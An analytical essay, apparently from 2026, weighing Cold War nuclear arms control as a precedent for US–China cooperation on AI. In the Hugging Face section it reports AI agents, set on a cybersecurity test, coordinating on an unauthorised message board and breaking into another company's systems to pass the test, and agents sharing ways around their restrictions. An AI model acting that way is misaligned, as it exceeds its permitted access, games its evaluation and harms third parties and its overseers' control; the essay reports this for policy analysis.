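# US–Soviet Arms Control and the Case for AI Cooperation Between Ideological Rivals

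## The claim, the rivalry and the agreements

From the late 1940s until 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union competed for influence in the Cold War without fighting each other directly. The United States led a bloc of mostly capitalist states, the Soviet Union led a bloc of communist ones, and each regarded the other's political system as illegitimate. The two governments still signed several agreements on nuclear weapons, including the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. Scientists from both blocs also met privately at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957.

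The United States and China now lead the world in artificial intelligence, and they too are rivals with opposed political systems. Henry Kissinger, who had helped negotiate the ABM Treaty as President Nixon's national security adviser, and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison made an early and prominent case for applying the Cold War record to them. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) urged the American and Chinese presidents to begin talks on AI, arguing that even "deadly rivals" had found common interests in the nuclear age. *The coming US-China rapprochement*, published in the newsletter Nonzero, reported that some American analysts who favour a hard line on China reason the same way. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *Can Washington and China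 Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) compares these steps with those the superpowers took.

### The argument

Set out in steps, the inference runs as follows.

1. The United States and the Soviet Union were ideological enemies: each held the other's political system to be illegitimate and expected something else to replace it.
2. While they were enemies, they agreed to limit nuclear weapons, the decisive military technology of their time.
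3. Therefore ideological enmity does not, by itself, prevent two states from limiting a decisive technology.

If both premises hold, it is false that rivals of this kind never restrain their weapons by agreement, because one counterexample refutes a universal rule. But enmity may still make agreements rarer, slower or weaker, or limit them to matters on which neither side gives up much.

The same history does not show that the United States and China are likely to cooperate on AI if their leaders try, though many people draw that stronger conclusion. One patient's recovery proves that a disease is not always fatal, but a doctor can infer little from it about the next patient's chances without knowing why the first recovered. Likewise, anyone who expects an AI agreement because the superpowers reached nuclear ones has to show what produced those agreements and that the same causes are present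 now.

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) claims instead that mutual restraint in developing the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state. Even if that is right, restraint may not happen. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), the political scientist Jane Vaynman describes the familiar difficulty that two adversaries may both be better off under a lasting agreement, yet at any given moment each has a reason to seek an advantage, often in secret. A state that wrongly trusts its rival can end up worse off than if it had kept arming.

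Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China in the Biden White House, accepts that rivals can cooperate but doubts that the United States and China soon will. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* (2026), he calls an agreement on AI development "exceedingly unlikely" under present conditions, though he thinks the two countries will eventually need an agreement. In his reading, every bilateral treaty on strategic arms came either when the two sides were roughly equal or after one of them had decided it could not win. He puts American laboratories six months to a year ahead of Chinese ones, and China still believes it can overtake them.

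Others attack the second premise. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argued in a July essay that China wants AI arms control partly because it intends to cheat while American firms obey the law, as the Soviet Union supposedly did with nuclear agreements. The objection matters because a treaty that one side ignores limits only the other. But it has to be tested treaty by treaty, since a Soviet violation of one agreement would not show that the others failed to constrain the Soviet Union.

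### A total rivalry

The first premise is easier to defend. According to Soviet doctrine, capitalism would give way to communism everywhere, while American leaders held that all peoples were entitled to free elections and individual rights. Because both claims covered the whole world, leaders on both sides could see a change of government in a small, distant country as a gain or a loss.

Each side also expected to outlast the other. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told Western ambassadors in 1956 that "we will bury you", meaning that communism would survive capitalism. In 1982 President Reagan predicted that Marxism-Leninism would end on the "ash-heap of history", and he later called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". In 1987 he signed a treaty with it that eliminated both countries' intermediate-range ground-launched missiles.

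The superpowers also kept fighting through other countries while they negotiated. ChinaFile's *U.S.-Soviet Détente and the Future of U.S.-China Relations* lists proxy wars in Vietnam, the Middle East, South Asia and Africa during détente, the easing of tension in the 1970s. The Soviet Union and its allies invaded Czechoslovakia seven weeks after the NPT opened for signature. Nixon flew to Moscow to sign the ABM Treaty less than three weeks after ordering the mining of the ports of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally.

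The hostility eased in 1972, however. Three days after signing the ABM Treaty, Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed a set of Basic Principles. According to ChinaFile, each side acknowledged the other's legitimacy as a state and promised not to interfere in its internal affairs. Washington then criticised Soviet human rights abuses less, and Moscow toned down its attacks on capitalism. By then, the two were arguably no longer enemies in the full sense of the first premise. The Test Ban Treaty and the NPT are better evidence that enemies can reach agreements, because they predate the Basic Principles.

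Supporters of the comparison can add that, according to the ChinaFile essay, China and the United States have fewer points of friction around the world than the United States and the Soviet Union had in 1969. If so, ideology should be less of an obstacle now than it was then, although other obstacles may be greater.

### The agreements

| Date | Agreement or forum | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| July 1957 | First Pugwash conference | Brought together 22 scientists, Americans and Soviets among them, to assess the dangers of nuclear weapons |
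| Signed 5 August 1963; in force 10 October 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | Banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground |
| Opened for signature 1 July 1968; in force 5 March 1970 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Committed states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them |
| Signed 26 May 1972; in force 3 October 1972 | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Barred the two superpowers from defending their whole territory against missiles |

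These four items restricted the superpowers to very different degrees. Pugwash restricted nobody, because its participants attended as private individuals, according to the encyclopedia entry *Pugwash Conferences*, and could not commit any government. The NPT mainly restricted other countries. According to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026), states without nuclear weapons must not acquire them, while those that have them undertake to pursue disarmament. Only the Test Ban Treaty and the ABM Treaty put specific limits on what the United States and the Soviet Union did with their own weapons, and the test ban, which Britain also signed as an original party, still allowed underground testing.

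Both treaties also allowed withdrawal. Article IV of the test ban, reproduced in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, lets a party leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) has a similar clause with six months' notice. President George W. Bush invoked it in December 2001, and the United States formally withdrew on 13 June 2002, according to the reference page *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. So neither superpower had to rely on the other's permanent good faith for its survival. The NPT remains in force. It has been joined by 191 states and ratified by more countries than any other arms limitation agreement, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*.

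### Terms from the nuclear age and from AI

**Arms control** is broader than disarmament. Vaynman adopts the 1961 definition by the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, which covers all military cooperation between "potential enemies" that makes war less likely, less violent or less costly to prepare for. Such cooperation can leave arsenals at their existing size or even let them grow. Taken literally, the definition also covers telephone hotlines and advance notice of missile tests. Lonergan uses the term more narrowly. She classes the American and Chinese steps of September 2026 as confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding without limiting what either side can build, and says they are not arms control. The distinction matters because a hotline between enemies is much weaker evidence for the argument above than a limit on their weapons.

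**Deterrence** means preventing an attack by threatening harm far greater than any gain. Nuclear strategists distinguished a first strike, which aims to destroy the enemy's weapons before the enemy can use them, from a second strike, in which the victim retaliates with whatever weapons survive. Deterrence works only if enough weapons survive and the attacker believes the victim would use them. Kissinger and Allison report that by 1962, American intelligence estimated that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike. Once both sides can retaliate on that scale, they are mutually vulnerable, and a defence that could stop the retaliation becomes dangerous because it might tempt its owner to strike first. FAS's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* explains that the ABM Treaty addressed this danger by leaving each country's retaliatory missiles able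 to get through.

**Verification** means checking whether the other side is keeping an agreement. It can deter cheating, or at least give the victim time to respond. It also carries a risk, because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see things that would be useful in a war.

**Frontier AI** refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Writers on regulation usually add that these models may be able to seriously harm public safety. **Compute** is the processing power that developers use to train and run the models, and it comes from specialised chips. Some researchers treat these chips as AI's closest equivalent to uranium, because they are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. But chips emit no radiation for a detector to find, and anyone who obtains a trained model's numerical weights can copy the model without training a new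 one.

**Loss of control** means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) sets out the reasoning of the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton. An AI system pursues a task through sub-goals, and gaining more control is a useful sub-goal for almost any task, so a sufficiently capable system might seek power that nobody meant it to have. Other experts see little hard evidence for this. The risk has no close nuclear counterpart, because a warhead may go off by accident or on a false alarm but does not pursue goals.

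### From nuclear weapons to AI

Kissinger and Allison based their case on specific dangers that each superpower could reduce only with the other's help or restraint, rather than on goodwill. Neither superpower wanted more states to have the bomb. Each had reason to care how well the other guarded its arsenal, since a weapon stolen in one country might go off in the other. Kissinger and Allison drew on such "islands of shared interests" to propose a private meeting on AI between the American and Chinese presidents, an advisory group of scientists from both countries, and, in the longer run, an international AI agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

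They also used this history to dismiss calls to pause AI development, abolish AI or place it under a global authority, comparing them with failed proposals from the 1940s. No great power, they wrote, has ever forgone a technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. Even in this sympathetic reading, the Cold War is a precedent only for limits on a technology that both sides continue to develop.

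The essay names three differences between the cases. Governments built nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI. Rivals can count warheads and missiles, but AI is digital and hard to observe. AI also develops too fast for negotiations that last decades. Kissinger and Allison considered the differences "at least as significant as the similarities". A year later, in *The National Insecurity of AI*, Allison (2024) judged them more salient than the similarities, although he still told sceptics of talks with China to consult the nuclear record.

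The political scientist Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. She repeatedly found the same objections to the comparison, along with two more. AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, and no event comparable to the bombing of Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers. She replies that much of the research does not need the two technologies to be alike. Some authors borrow concepts such as deterrence. Others look for mistakes to avoid, and often find one in the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy that Moscow rejected, on one account, as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Others cite such ambitious plans as evidence that governments once took radical ideas seriously.

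This is a good defence of studying the nuclear case, but it gives little support to a forecast, because concepts and warnings can be useful whether or not an AI agreement is likely. Hatz also reports the researchers' own caution that the nuclear age happened only once and can't be rerun under different conditions. Her sample probably leans towards people who already find the comparison useful, because she selected works that set out to draw lessons from nuclear history.

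The differences do not weaken the modest conclusion, which is about how enmity affects states, whatever the technology, but they do count against the claim that cooperation on AI is likely. The current state of nuclear arms control also counts against that claim. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that year's NPT review conference ended without consensus. In *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), the university institute Perry World House doubts that anyone can rebuild the treaty-based approach of the superpower era, though it sees some momentum for cooperation on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons.

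### How often adversaries agree

Arms control agreements are a recurring but uncommon part of international politics. Vaynman counts about 225 since 1713, the date of the earliest she could identify, or about seven a decade worldwide. The total is only somewhat higher than the number of wars between states.

The figure probably overstates the prospects for rivals like the United States and China, because it includes terms that victors imposed on the defeated, such as the Treaty of Versailles, and agreements between states that were already fairly friendly. But it leaves out unwritten restraint, such as the superpowers' informal agreement not to interfere with each other's surveillance. It also counts only successes, not the cases where rivals could have reached an agreement and did not, so it cannot give a probability for any particular pair of states.

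## Crises and the Limited Test Ban Treaty

The superpowers signed the Test Ban Treaty about nine months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when they came closer to nuclear war than at any other time. The scare may have helped produce the treaty, but diplomats had been negotiating a test ban for four years before Cuba, and an earlier crisis had wrecked their talks just as they were getting close. This history casts doubt on the idea that rivals agree only after a scare. If they did, the United States and China might do little about AI until something went badly wrong.

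### Fallout and the moratorium

The campaign against testing grew out of fears for public health. A nuclear explosion in the open air throws up radioactive debris, which comes down as fallout, often far from the test site. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to the National Security Archive (2003), an American research institute. The American "Bravo" test of 1954 was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Its fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and contributed to the death of a crew member. By 1959, wheat and milk in the northern United States contained radioactive deposits, according to the JFK Library.

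Alexander Akalovsky, a member of the American negotiating team, recalled big demonstrations in 1958, especially in England, in an oral history collected by ADST, an American association for diplomatic studies. President Eisenhower worried about his country's reputation, and complained in 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". His advisers disagreed about whether to stop testing. Lewis Strauss, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, played down the danger of fallout. He and senior Pentagon officials wanted to keep testing so that the United States would stay ahead.

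The Soviet Union had proposed a test ban in 1955, but as part of a disarmament plan that would also have closed every foreign military base. In *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, Kimball and Boese (2003) regard the proposals of those years mainly as propaganda. In March 1958 Moscow announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva that summer and concluded that a network of monitoring stations could verify compliance with a ban, and Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year. All three nuclear powers rushed through a last round of tests in September and October, then held no full-scale tests for nearly three years.

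The first halt to testing came after years of public alarm, rather than a brush with war, and after a Soviet announcement that put Washington under great political pressure to respond.

### Twenty inspections or three

Talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958 and soon stalled over underground tests. Either side could detect an explosion in the air from abroad, because fallout drifts across borders. An underground explosion mostly shows up as a tremor on a seismograph, and so does an earthquake. American officials therefore wanted the right to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. According to a history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, released by the LBJ Library (2025), Washington considered a limited number of inspections each year necessary to deter or detect cheating, while Moscow held that each country's own instruments were enough.

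Eisenhower also hoped that inspections would open Soviet society to "qualified observers". Khrushchev's complaints about spying were more than a pretext, because he had greatly exaggerated how many nuclear weapons he could deliver. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had agreed to ban all tests except small underground ones, which they would suspend for a time. Only the number of inspections and the length of the suspension remained unresolved, and the leaders were to settle both at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory. The summit collapsed, and the test ban talks made no real progress for the rest of Eisenhower's presidency.

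The argument over numbers went on for three more years. A 1963 TIME chronology and documents from the National Security Archive give the main positions.

| Date | Inspections a year the United States wanted | Inspections a year the Soviet Union offered |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

The American figure of 20 inspections was meant to cover a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 a year. The number mattered because it affected the chance of catching a cheater. If a cheater hid one explosion among 100 unexplained tremors, and inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test, 20 inspections would catch the cheater 20 per cent of the time and three inspections 3 per cent. If the cheater needed five explosions to develop a weapon, the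 chance of catching at least one would rise to about two in three with 20 inspections, but only to about one in seven with three. Real inspectors would do better, since they would visit the most suspicious sites first.

How likely detection had to be was a political judgement. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's second secretary of state, would have settled for an imperfect system because it would still discourage cheating, whereas conservative Republicans in the Senate insisted on an ironclad one. The dispute also rested partly on new American data from 1959 that turned out to be wrong. The data suggested that underground tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought, and the American side pressed the point.

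Relations then got worse. At a summit in Vienna in June 1961, Khrushchev told the new president, John F. Kennedy, that the Western powers would lose their access to Berlin and that resistance would mean war, according to the JFK Library. On 1 September, with the Berlin crisis still growing, the Soviet Union resumed testing. It exploded 31 bombs in three months, including the largest in history. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, responded that month by proposing a ban on atmospheric tests alone, which would need no inspectors, but Moscow refused. The United States resumed underground testing within weeks and atmospheric testing in April 1962. In 1962 the four nuclear powers, which now included France, carried out a record 178 tests.

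While the tests went on, two American officials wrote the treaty that the superpowers would eventually sign. James Goodby had decided early in 1962 that a complete ban was out of reach. That summer, alongside the treaty for a complete ban, he and Thomas Pickering drafted a second one that banned tests everywhere except underground. Goodby had found that Kennedy listened to Macmillan, so he passed ideas to the British embassy, which sent them to London, and Macmillan put them to Kennedy. On 27 August the Western negotiators offered the Soviet side a choice between the two drafts, but it turned down both.

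### From Cuba to Moscow

In October 1962 American reconnaissance aircraft found Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, and after almost two weeks Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. The crisis shook both men. Khrushchev described two powers facing each other, "each with its finger on the button". Kennedy told a White House meeting that it was "insane" that two men on opposite sides of the world could end civilisation.

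They first returned to the treaty they could not agree on. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept inspections after all, two or three a year. The Americans came down to seven, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides agreed on how the inspections would work. Goodby recalled that the American negotiators wanted to know what inspectors could do before discussing numbers, so that they could defend a low figure to the Senate. The Soviet negotiators would discuss only the number. Meanwhile, Khrushchev kept rejecting a limited ban until late spring.

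Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev continued to discuss a test ban in private letters, and in April 1963 Kennedy and Macmillan proposed sending senior envoys to Moscow. In a speech at American University on 10 June, Kennedy announced the Moscow talks, called for an end to the Cold War, and promised that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. The Soviet government broadcast a full translation and allowed its newspapers to print the text. On 2 July Khrushchev announced that he would accept a ban that did not cover underground tests and that he was withdrawing his offer of inspections.

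Averell Harriman, Kennedy's envoy, still had instructions to get the most comprehensive ban he could. At their first meeting, on 15 July, Khrushchev ruled out even one inspection. He compared American assurances that inspectors would not spy to a cat's promise to eat only the mice and leave the bacon. Carl Kaysen, another member of the delegation, remembered that the Americans telephoned Soviet geophysicists they knew, who were experts on underground testing, and nobody answered. The delegation concluded that the Soviets would not negotiate a comprehensive ban. It had brought Goodby's 1962 draft, and after about ten days the three governments agreed to that text with very minor changes. They signed the treaty on 5 August.

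The two sides avoided having to settle whether to allow three inspections or seven by excluding underground tests from the treaty, since only those tests required inspectors. Each side could then watch for violations from outside the other's territory. The drawbacks of letting underground testing continue became clear later.

### Berlin and a non-nuclear West Germany

In *What History Can Teach*, Cameron (2020) presents the historian Marc Trachtenberg's alternative explanation, that the treaty was partly about Germany. American, British and French troops held West Berlin, which lay deep inside communist East Germany. In 1958 and again in 1961 Khrushchev demanded that they leave, which many people in the West saw as a test of American resolve. Trachtenberg argues that Khrushchev was mainly worried that West Germany might build nuclear weapons and then challenge the division of the country,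 and that he put pressure on Berlin to warn Western governments indirectly about that danger. Kennedy's secretary of state, Dean Rusk, thought Moscow might treat an independent West German nuclear force as a cause for war.

The obvious trade was for the Soviet Union to leave West Berlin alone and for West Germany to forgo nuclear weapons. Kennedy was considering such a deal by mid-1961, but he was unwilling to force it on an ally. On Trachtenberg's account, failure in Cuba then persuaded Khrushchev that his policy of confrontation had run its course. The Test Ban Treaty let the two governments make the trade without announcing it, because a country without nuclear weapons will find it much harder to develop them if it has promised not to test in the atmosphere. American and Soviet officials also implicitly agreed that West Germany would stay non-nuclear as long as West Berlin was safe. The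 United States backed this up by agreeing to keep a large force in Germany more or less permanently.

If Trachtenberg is right, the treaty was the public part of a wider political settlement, and fear of nuclear war was only one reason for it. Cameron notes that scholars still disagree about whether West Germany wanted the bomb, but Trachtenberg's explanation depends only on the Soviet government having feared that it did. Under his explanation, the treaty is also harder to copy, because a scare over AI might make two leaders want an agreement but would not by itself give them a dispute as important as Berlin for the agreement to help settle.

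### Less fallout, more testing underground

The treaty also let each side keep what its armed forces most wanted. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's senior military officers, argued that the United States could keep its nuclear superiority only through energetic testing "in all environments". Their opposition could have defeated the treaty in the Senate. Kennedy won them over by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told senators that the ban might even increase the American lead, because the United States was better at underground testing than the Soviet Union. He privately told the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, that both their countries should "continue to expand their forces". The Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19.

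McNamara's argument shows how little the administration thought it was giving up in the treaty. It does not prove that the treaty favoured the United States, because he was trying to persuade doubtful audiences to support it.

In *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, Burr and Montford call the end of superpower testing in the atmosphere a major public health success. They cite a government study that tentatively found that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. France and China did not join the treaty and kept testing above ground, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

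The arms race continued, however. The superpowers tested underground for three more decades, and the National Security Archive concludes that the treaty helped them develop weapons by making such tests routine. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, judges that the treaty "did little to limit" the arms race, although it helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. Kimball and Boese add that fallout had been the most visible and hated part of the arms race, and that public pressure for a complete ban declined once fallout did. Governments did not finish negotiating one until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

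The Limited Test Ban Treaty is a mixed precedent for the argument that enemies can restrain a decisive technology. Two hostile governments accepted a binding limit on their own weapons programmes and stopped testing in the atmosphere. But the treaty limited only where they could test, so they could keep developing almost any weapon.

### What the crisis contributed

The timing of the Soviet Union's acceptance is evidence that the Cuban missile crisis helped bring about the treaty. The Western powers proposed starting with a ban on atmospheric tests in February 1960, suggested one again in September 1961, and presented a full draft in August 1962. Moscow refused each time, then accepted almost the same draft in July 1963. Since the text had hardly changed, the reason must lie in the events of those eleven months, of which the crisis was by far the largest. Goodby, who had watched the Soviet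 side ignore his draft, thought there was "clearly a lot" in the view that coming so close to nuclear war had changed both leaders' minds.

Other things had changed too. The Soviet Union's quarrel with China had become open, and Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate Beijing. In September 1961 the Soviet Union had only just resumed atmospheric testing, so a ban would have stopped its programme at the start. By 1963 both superpowers had finished an enormous round of tests and probably had less to lose from a ban. It is hard to say how much each of these changes mattered, but the eight months between the crisis and Khrushchev's change of position suggest that the scare was not enough by itself.

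Crises do not always help arms control. The U-2 affair of 1960 ended talks that were close to success, and the testing moratorium collapsed during the Berlin crisis of 1961. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue* discusses political scientist Joslyn Barnhart's explanation of the U-2 case. She argues that Khrushchev was ready to improve relations with Eisenhower, and would have continued even after the plane came down if Eisenhower had not publicly flaunted American spying. In her account, Khrushchev was humiliated and felt he had to escalate.

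But Cuba also humiliated Khrushchev. He had to withdraw his missiles publicly, yet within two months he was offering concessions, so humiliation alone can hardly explain why he reacted differently to the two crises. The U-2 affair did not bring either leader close to war, and it taught Khrushchev that being friendly to Washington had brought him an insult, so confrontation looked to him like the way to recover his standing. Cuba frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and because Khrushchev's own gamble had failed, confrontation now looked to him like the mistake. Kennedy's speech in June 1963 then let him change course without seeming to surrender.

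When the Cuban Missile Crisis made both sides more willing to negotiate, a draft of a limited test ban already existed. If Goodby and Pickering had not written it the summer before Harriman went to Moscow, he would have arrived with a complete ban that Khrushchev had already decided to reject, and the diplomats would have had to devise an alternative before that willingness faded.

A crisis seems to help when it frightens the leaders on both sides and discredits confrontation, and when a workable draft agreement already exists. These conditions are only a reasonable hypothesis, because they come from one success and two failures. The draft also has to impose few enough sacrifices on each side's armed forces that they will tolerate it, as the Limited Test Ban Treaty did.

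### An AI accident at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to the American company OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a very hard cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them found ways to communicate on an unauthorised message board, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Axios reported in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) that roughly 700 joined the attack. They were looking for information to help them pass the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI made it public on 21 July.

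This is a small example of loss of control, since the agents did something that their developer neither intended nor noticed in time to prevent. Two months later, Washington and Beijing set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They had agreed to talks before OpenAI's announcement, so the order of events does not suggest that the incident brought them together, as people who expect an AI equivalent of Cuba might have hoped. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported ten days before the announcement that Trump and Xi had agreed to start talks on AI safety at their Beijing summit in May. On the day of the announcement, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described a meeting that officials were already planning.

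The break-in may still have influenced the agenda. By early September American officials wanted to discuss how to monitor cyberattacks directed by AI. Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) reports that they had also suggested asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, described the talks more broadly in public. On 20 September he told reporters that he wanted a shared view of "common goals and common threats", according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). In an October interview he listed AI agents that nobody controls, and attacks by criminals or terrorists using AI to develop cyber or biological weapons. He did not name Hugging Face in either report.

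Bessent did name another incident. He said in the interview that the Chinese model Kimi had sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic, and that this had helped make the Chinese realise how powerful the technology was (Brown 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). If he is right, a leak of China's own data impressed Beijing more than a spectacular failure at an American company. But this is an American official's account of what Chinese officials think, given while he was trying to persuade the public that talks were worthwhile.

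Chinese officials gave different reasons. Their ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called for "guardrails and brakes" and said the next round of talks would help prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026). Misuse is something people do with AI, but no person had directed the attack at Hugging Face. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that in mid-September the Chinese foreign ministry also pushed back against American companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering".

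The break-in met few of the conditions that made the Cuban missile crisis useful. It did not put both countries in danger. Imran Khalid's *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026) notes that no Chinese model, laboratory or engineer was involved in the break-in. The only Chinese connection was helpful. Sherman's *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026) reports that Hugging Face turned to a freely available Chinese model for its investigation after safeguards in the models it tried first blocked its work.

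The break-in also did not discredit the policy of racing ahead. Trump continued to resist calls to slow AI development, arguing that slowing down would help China catch up. When Brown's interviewer asked Bessent about executives who feared losing control of their models, he answered, "Well, then they should slow down", but he left the responsibility with the companies. A Chinese leader could take an American accident as a sign that his rival is careless and that China should press on.

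The last condition, having a draft ready, fits better. Officials had a modest proposal for an incident channel ready when the leaders met, and the leaders adopted it. In November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent was still describing the aim as reducing risks and avoiding misunderstandings while the two countries kept competing. The closest AI equivalent of the 1962 draft would be a limit on some dangerous activity that each government could check from outside the other's laboratories.

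### Time to learn from an accident

The Cuban missile crisis lasted long enough for Kennedy and Khrushchev to reconsider, and they could end it because each commanded the forces that threatened the other. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, argues that most AI risk is different. A few states hold nuclear arsenals and control them through chains of command, while AI models spread through markets and across borders. If AI agents escaped their developer's control, an agreement between two presidents to step back would not stop them.

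The Hugging Face attack lasted several days before Hugging Face stopped it. Two METR staff members and a scientist from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what had happened. Their report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), covers events between 26 June and 13 July and was published on 26 August. The attack failed to spread, but the public still waited about six weeks for an outside account. A faster or more damaging accident might be over, or impossible to stop, before anyone understood its cause.

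Diplomacy would take longer still. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, the superpowers needed nine months to agree on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, even with a draft already written. They could use that draft because nuclear testing had changed little between 1962 and 1963. ChinaTalk observed in 2024 that new weapons generally took about a decade to reach the battlefield during the Cold War, whereas new AI capabilities were arriving every few months. Drafting an AI agreement in advance would therefore save time only if negotiators kept revising it.

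The most useful AI near miss would frighten governments without doing irreparable harm, as the Cuban missile crisis did. But Kennedy and Khrushchev knew what they had escaped, because everyone had seen what a nuclear weapon did to Hiroshima. Without a comparable AI disaster, people can reasonably disagree about how bad a near miss could have been, and a government that wants to keep racing can dismiss the warning.

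Fallout may be the more hopeful precedent. It built up over years, scientists could measure it in milk, and it alarmed the public enough to help bring about a moratorium without the superpowers first coming close to war. A series of smaller AI accidents could have the same effect if companies reported them and outsiders could check the reports. Khalid describes an earlier accident in the spring of 2026, when OpenAI agents took over a disused German website and posted on it about 18,000 times, partly to share ways around their restrictions. But public pressure tends to produce remedies for the harm that people can see, as it did in 1963, when the superpowers agreed to stop the tests that spread fallout but kept testing underground.

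## A shared interest in stopping others: the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Test Ban Treaty only made nuclear weapons harder for other countries to develop. The NPT forbade every member that had not exploded one before 1967 to own them. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of it together and aimed it at third countries, including their own allies. It is also the Cold War agreement that is easiest to imagine adapting to AI, since Washington and Beijing would both lose if terrorists or dozens of other governments acquired the most dangerous systems.

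### Why the superpowers turned against proliferation

The superpowers had not always wanted to limit the number of nuclear states. In the 1950s the Soviet Union helped China's nuclear programme, and the United States began sharing nuclear weapons with its NATO allies. Each hoped to gain by strengthening its allies.

China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964 and became the fifth nuclear power. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had called a Chinese bomb "the greatest single threat to the status quo". China's poverty made the test more alarming, because if a country the CIA considered "near the margin of bare subsistence" could build a bomb, many richer countries presumably could too. McNamara's list of countries that might soon do so included India, Japan, Australia, South Africa, Sweden, Israel and West Germany.

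According to Cameron, American officials had two main fears. Nuclear weapons equalise power, so a small state that had them could resist pressure from Washington. The weapons could also drag the superpowers into a war. If the United States intervened in a nuclear confrontation involving a Soviet ally, it might end up fighting the Soviet Union. If it stayed out, its allies everywhere might stop relying on its promises.

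After China's test, President Lyndon Johnson asked a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defence, what to do. According to the Belfer Center's *Preventing an Era of Nuclear Anarchy*, the committee debated whether some proliferation might be tolerable or even desirable, and whether to look for common ground with Moscow. Its members unanimously concluded that the spread of nuclear weapons would harm the United States even if the new nuclear states were friendly. They expected each new nuclear state to prompt others to build weapons, and thought it would be "unrealistic to hope" that West Germany would abstain if India and Egypt went nuclear.

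China had used Soviet help to build a bomb and then become a rival, but the Soviet government worried most about West Germany. A Soviet diplomat at the United Nations said in the late 1960s that the NPT was "directed against" West Germany. He thought that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, but that a West German one would raise the danger of a third world war.

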